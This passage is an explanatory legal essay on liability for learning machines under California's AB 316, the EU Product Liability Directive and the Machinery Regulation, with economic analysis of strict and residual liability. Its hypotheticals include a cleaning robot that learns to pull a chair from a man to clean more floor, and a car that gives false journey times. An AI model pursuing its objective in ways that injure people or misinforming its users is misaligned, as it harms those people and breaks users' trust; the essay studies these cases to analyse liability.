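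The law does much less about Calo's problem. The designers in his example claimed that nobody could have foreseen carbon monoxide poisoning, not that the car was to blame, and AB 316 expressly allows them to present evidence for that claim. Courts may find it difficult to keep the two arguments apart, because the same evidence about how the software learned to charge the battery could support either. A judge might have to tell the jury that it may use this evidence to decide what the designers could have foreseen, but not to excuse them because the car acted by itself.

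The manufacturer could also blame the homeowner for not fitting a carbon monoxide alarm, since AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault. But arguing that the homeowner should have foreseen the danger could undermine the company's main defence, which is that nobody could have foreseen carbon monoxide in the house.

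## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

California's AB 316 removes one defense for a company whose machine has hurt somebody, but a victim who sues for negligence must still prove that the company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes companies pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took all reasonable care. This is strict liability, which the EU has applied to products since 1985. The Directive replaces the 1985 one and expressly covers software, including AI systems.

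Under a correction published in May 2026, the Directive applies to products that companies first sell or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Each of the 27 member states also has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and Poland, had prepared drafts. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but not published a draft, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some countries will probably miss the deadline.

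### A robot that moves the chairs

Suppose a company based outside the EU starts selling a cleaning robot in spring 2027. The robot can move light furniture, and at first it cleans the dining room at fixed hours. In the autumn the company sends an update that lets each robot learn how to clean more floor per hour in its own home. One robot learns that the floor under a dining chair is easiest to reach just after somebody stands up, so it starts pulling chairs away at that moment. When the owner's father half rises from the table, the robot pulls his chair away, and he falls and breaks his hip as he sits back down.

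The injury is within the robot's sphere of responsibility. Moving furniture is part of its task, it could have left the chair alone, and everyone knows that pulling a chair away can make someone fall. The Directive, however, determines only which companies must compensate the father.

He can claim from the manufacturer. If another firm supplied faulty learning software, he can claim the full amount from that firm instead, because a software developer counts as a manufacturer. Since the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, he can claim from the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop is normally liable only if he cannot find a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. None of these companies can use a contract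 to avoid liability to him.

The Directive does not make people liable merely for using a robot. If a care home used the same robot and it broke a resident's hip, the resident could claim from the manufacturer under the Directive, but would need some other law, such as negligence, to claim from the home.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property and the loss of private data. This is narrower than Hutler and colleagues' idea of harm. A robot that embarrasses a resident in front of her neighbours has harmed her in their sense, but the company would owe her nothing under the Directive unless she became ill as a result.

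### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its technical features and the needs of its intended users. Under the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles, the standard is what the public at large may expect. The recitals in the version that went for signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also state that a company cannot make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong.

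The directive partly settles the earlier question about an eldercare robot without a microphone. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A robot sold as a whole-house fall monitor is therefore probably defective if it cannot hear sounds from the bedrooms. The widow's companion robot is a harder case, because the recitals distinguish a lack of safety from a lack of fitness for use. Advertisements showing frail people living alone would help her claim, but a court might still decide that the robot was safe but of little use in an emergency.

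The robot that moves chairs is easier to classify as defective, since nobody expects a cleaner to take a chair from someone who is about to sit on it. A product can be defective without malfunctioning, so the robot could be defective even if, as the company could argue, it was cleaning more floor as intended.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, and this might be the company's best argument. However, the Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so the company would be liable for the habit even though the robot learned it months after the sale.

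The result would probably be the same if the robot had been able to learn from the start. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Abungu gives a similar reason for reforming American negligence law, but under the Directive the father does not have to show that choosing such a design was careless.

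The law treats a robot as a new product if its learning amounts to a "substantial modification". Where safety rules set no other threshold, this means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that alters or increases the danger. A substantial modification restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that a substantial modification or update could also bring a product sold before December 2026 under the new rules.

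### Where foreseeability returns

Although the father does not have to prove that anyone should have foreseen his fall, foreseeability still affects his claim. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", among other circumstances. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that the original proposal included "use and misuse". The final article covers only use, but the recitals still cover misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

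The boy who reached too early for a chess piece would easily fit that description. George McGee, the Tesla driver who dropped his phone, is a harder case. His lapse of concentration was foreseeable, but he was also speeding, and another recital limits foreseeable use to what may result from "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour.

Foreseeability matters more directly in the development risk defence. A company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew, so it is no defence that its engineers never considered a particular hazard.

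The relevant period also continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If other customers had complained in October about disappearing chairs, the company could hardly claim in November that the defect was undiscoverable. Even without complaints, a few weeks of trials in furnished homes would probably have revealed the defect.

But the defence, like foreseeability in negligence law, can depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. The company could describe it as "a habit of pulling chairs away from diners", which perhaps nobody had ever seen in a robot. The father's lawyer could describe it as "freedom to learn new ways of moving furniture near people, without any limit to protect them", which was obvious from the design. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports the lawyer's description, although the article containing the defence makes no exception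 for machines that learn. The lawyer's description is also more sensible, because if courts treated each new habit as a separate defect, companies with less predictable robots could use the defence more often.

Member states can exclude the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary will restrict it for medicines, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The kidney patient whose car exaggerated journey times so that she stayed at home might therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany if nobody could have discovered the defect. In either country, she would still have to show that the car was defective and that the false times made her illness worse.

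### The same accident under negligence law

The next table compares the father's claim under the Directive with an ordinary negligence claim. Each row changes the facts.

| What happened | Negligence | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company never tested the update in a furnished room | Liable | Liable |
| The company tested it with reasonable care and missed the habit, but the best available methods would have revealed the defect | Probably not liable | Liable |
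| No method known anywhere could have revealed the defect | Not liable | Not liable, unless national law excludes the defence |
| The company sent a correction, but the owner carelessly ignored it | In some countries, her carelessness reduces what the company owes her father | Her carelessness does not reduce what the company owes her father |

The second row shows the clearest difference. Reasonable companies do not run every possible test, but the Directive makes the company pay for harm caused by defects it missed. In most countries, however, the victim bears the loss in the third row, so the Directive is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

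The Directive also helps the father when the company was careless but he cannot prove it. He must normally prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. If his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

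The last row of the table would matter in a crash like McGee's, for which Tesla owed only a third of the compensation. Under the Directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If a European court found such a car defective, the victims could recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to reclaim part of it from the driver under national law. But if the injured person was at fault, the court may reduce the award or refuse it. If the owner of the cleaning robot had ignored the correction and then fallen herself, she might therefore receive less than her father would.

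### What the Machinery Regulation asks designers to foresee

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027. Like ISO 12100, it requires manufacturers to begin by determining the machine's limits, including its foreseeable misuse.

The manufacturer of a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must also consider hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise from "an intended evolution" of that behaviour. It must consider the kind of learning it planned, but need not predict every surprise. A company that wants its robot to find faster ways of cleaning should therefore consider how the robot might harm people by working faster. This duty is weaker if the company first thought of adding the learning software after the sale, as may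 have happened with the cleaning robot.

Other requirements depend less on prediction. The control system of a learning machine must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and people must always be able to correct it. These requirements turn Hutler and colleagues' limits of task and physical ability into design restrictions. A rule against moving any chair within a metre of a person would have protected the father, whatever the robot had learned about floors.

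Where appropriate, a learning machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. If the robot had announced that it was about to move the chair, the father might have looked behind him.

The Regulation does not cover every robot. It excludes cars, so it would not have helped the family in the garage. It also excludes some household appliances covered by other EU laws, which may include home cleaning robots. Where the Regulation applies, breaching it can affect a later claim under the Directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

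In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery is no longer subject to the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

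Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of about two years in which factory and warehouse workers lack protection designed for AI. It describes a forklift truck whose automatic brake fails to detect a person and leaves no record of why. The gap is real for matters such as the quality of training data, but the article overstates it by saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. The limits on learning machines apply from January 2027, as does a duty to record their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

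### Paying for accidents that nobody's negligence caused

According to the recitals, strict liability is the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. Economists instead defend it by its effect on incentives. Some accidents happen however careful people are, and under negligence law the victim usually bears the cost.

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a different rule for robots in two papers in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* in 2022. Under "manufacturer residual liability", operators and victims bear the cost of accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which nobody was negligent. The rule is meant to keep users careful and to give manufacturers a reason to invest in safer designs.

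Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 cleaning robots in use. Each year they cause ten accidents without anyone's negligence, and each accident costs €50,000 on average. A research programme costing €200,000 a year would cut the number of accidents to four.

| | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accidents | €500,000 | €200,000 |
| Cost of research | €0 | €200,000 |
| Total cost | €500,000 | €400,000 |
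| Total cost per robot | €50 | €40 |

The research saves €100,000 a year overall. But under negligence law the manufacturer already meets the standard of care, so it pays for none of the accidents and would lose €200,000 by doing the research. If it had to pay for the accidents, the research would save it money.

A court could in theory call the manufacturer negligent for not doing the research, but it is much harder for judges to decide whether a company should have spent another year inventing a better sensor than to check whether it tested its brakes. A manufacturer that pays for the accidents has to decide for itself whether the research is worth doing.

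The rule also affects prices. A competitor that skips the research has to recover €50 per robot, compared with €40 for the safer model. Guerra and her colleagues expect this difference to drive unsafe robots out of the market. They also expect operators to use robots at a more sensible level, because the price reflects the cost of accidents.

Negligence law might produce some of these benefits if buyers could tell which robots were safer, but few could detect the difference between ten and four accidents among 10,000 robots. Buyers also have less reason to pay for visitors' safety than for their own safety.

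The proposal works poorly when a manufacturer could have prevented a user's negligence. Applied simply, it would put the whole cost of McGee's crash on McGee, although Tesla had a record of his inattention. A manufacturer could gain by giving users instructions that few people can follow, such as watching a robot continuously for an hour, and then calling every lapse negligent. The Directive handles this better because it lets victims claim full compensation from the maker of a defective product even when a user was careless. But it does not make manufacturers pay for accidents without a defect, and it usually does not make them pay for defects that nobody could have discovered.

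#### Would it deter useful robots?

Business groups made this objection to the verdict against Tesla, and it applies even more strongly to liability without negligence. Suppose a robot prevents €300 worth of injuries a year and causes €50 worth. If the owner gets the benefit, she should still be willing to pay another €50 a year for the robot. But if most of the benefit goes to other people, as when a driverless car spares pedestrians, buyers may not pay the extra, and too few people will own one. A subsidy for safer cars would address this without leaving injured people to pay for their own injuries.

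Uncertainty may deter companies more than the average cost of accidents does. An insurer with no accident records for home robots that learn has to guess how often they hurt people, and may charge a small company more than it can afford. The development risk defence protects companies from some of this uncertainty by leaving the loss with the victim.

The evidence on innovation is mixed. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. The study predates modern robots, but it suggests that how much manufacturers pay matters more for innovation than whether liability depends on fault.

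#### Would users become careless?

If the manufacturer pays for accidents, owners may take less care to prevent them. This effect is unlikely to be large when owners risk injuring themselves, because they would still suffer the injury even if they were compensated. Guerra and her colleagues' rule also makes negligent operators pay, and the Directive lets courts reduce an injured person's award if that person was partly at fault.

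The worry is stronger when an owner's carelessness endangers someone else. If the daughter ignores the correction, the Directive leaves the manufacturer fully liable to her father, and she pays only if national law lets the company recover money from her. The company may rarely try, since suing customers is expensive and bad for business. But it could also make her carelessness less dangerous by installing the correction automatically overnight, or by stopping the robot from moving chairs until she accepts it.
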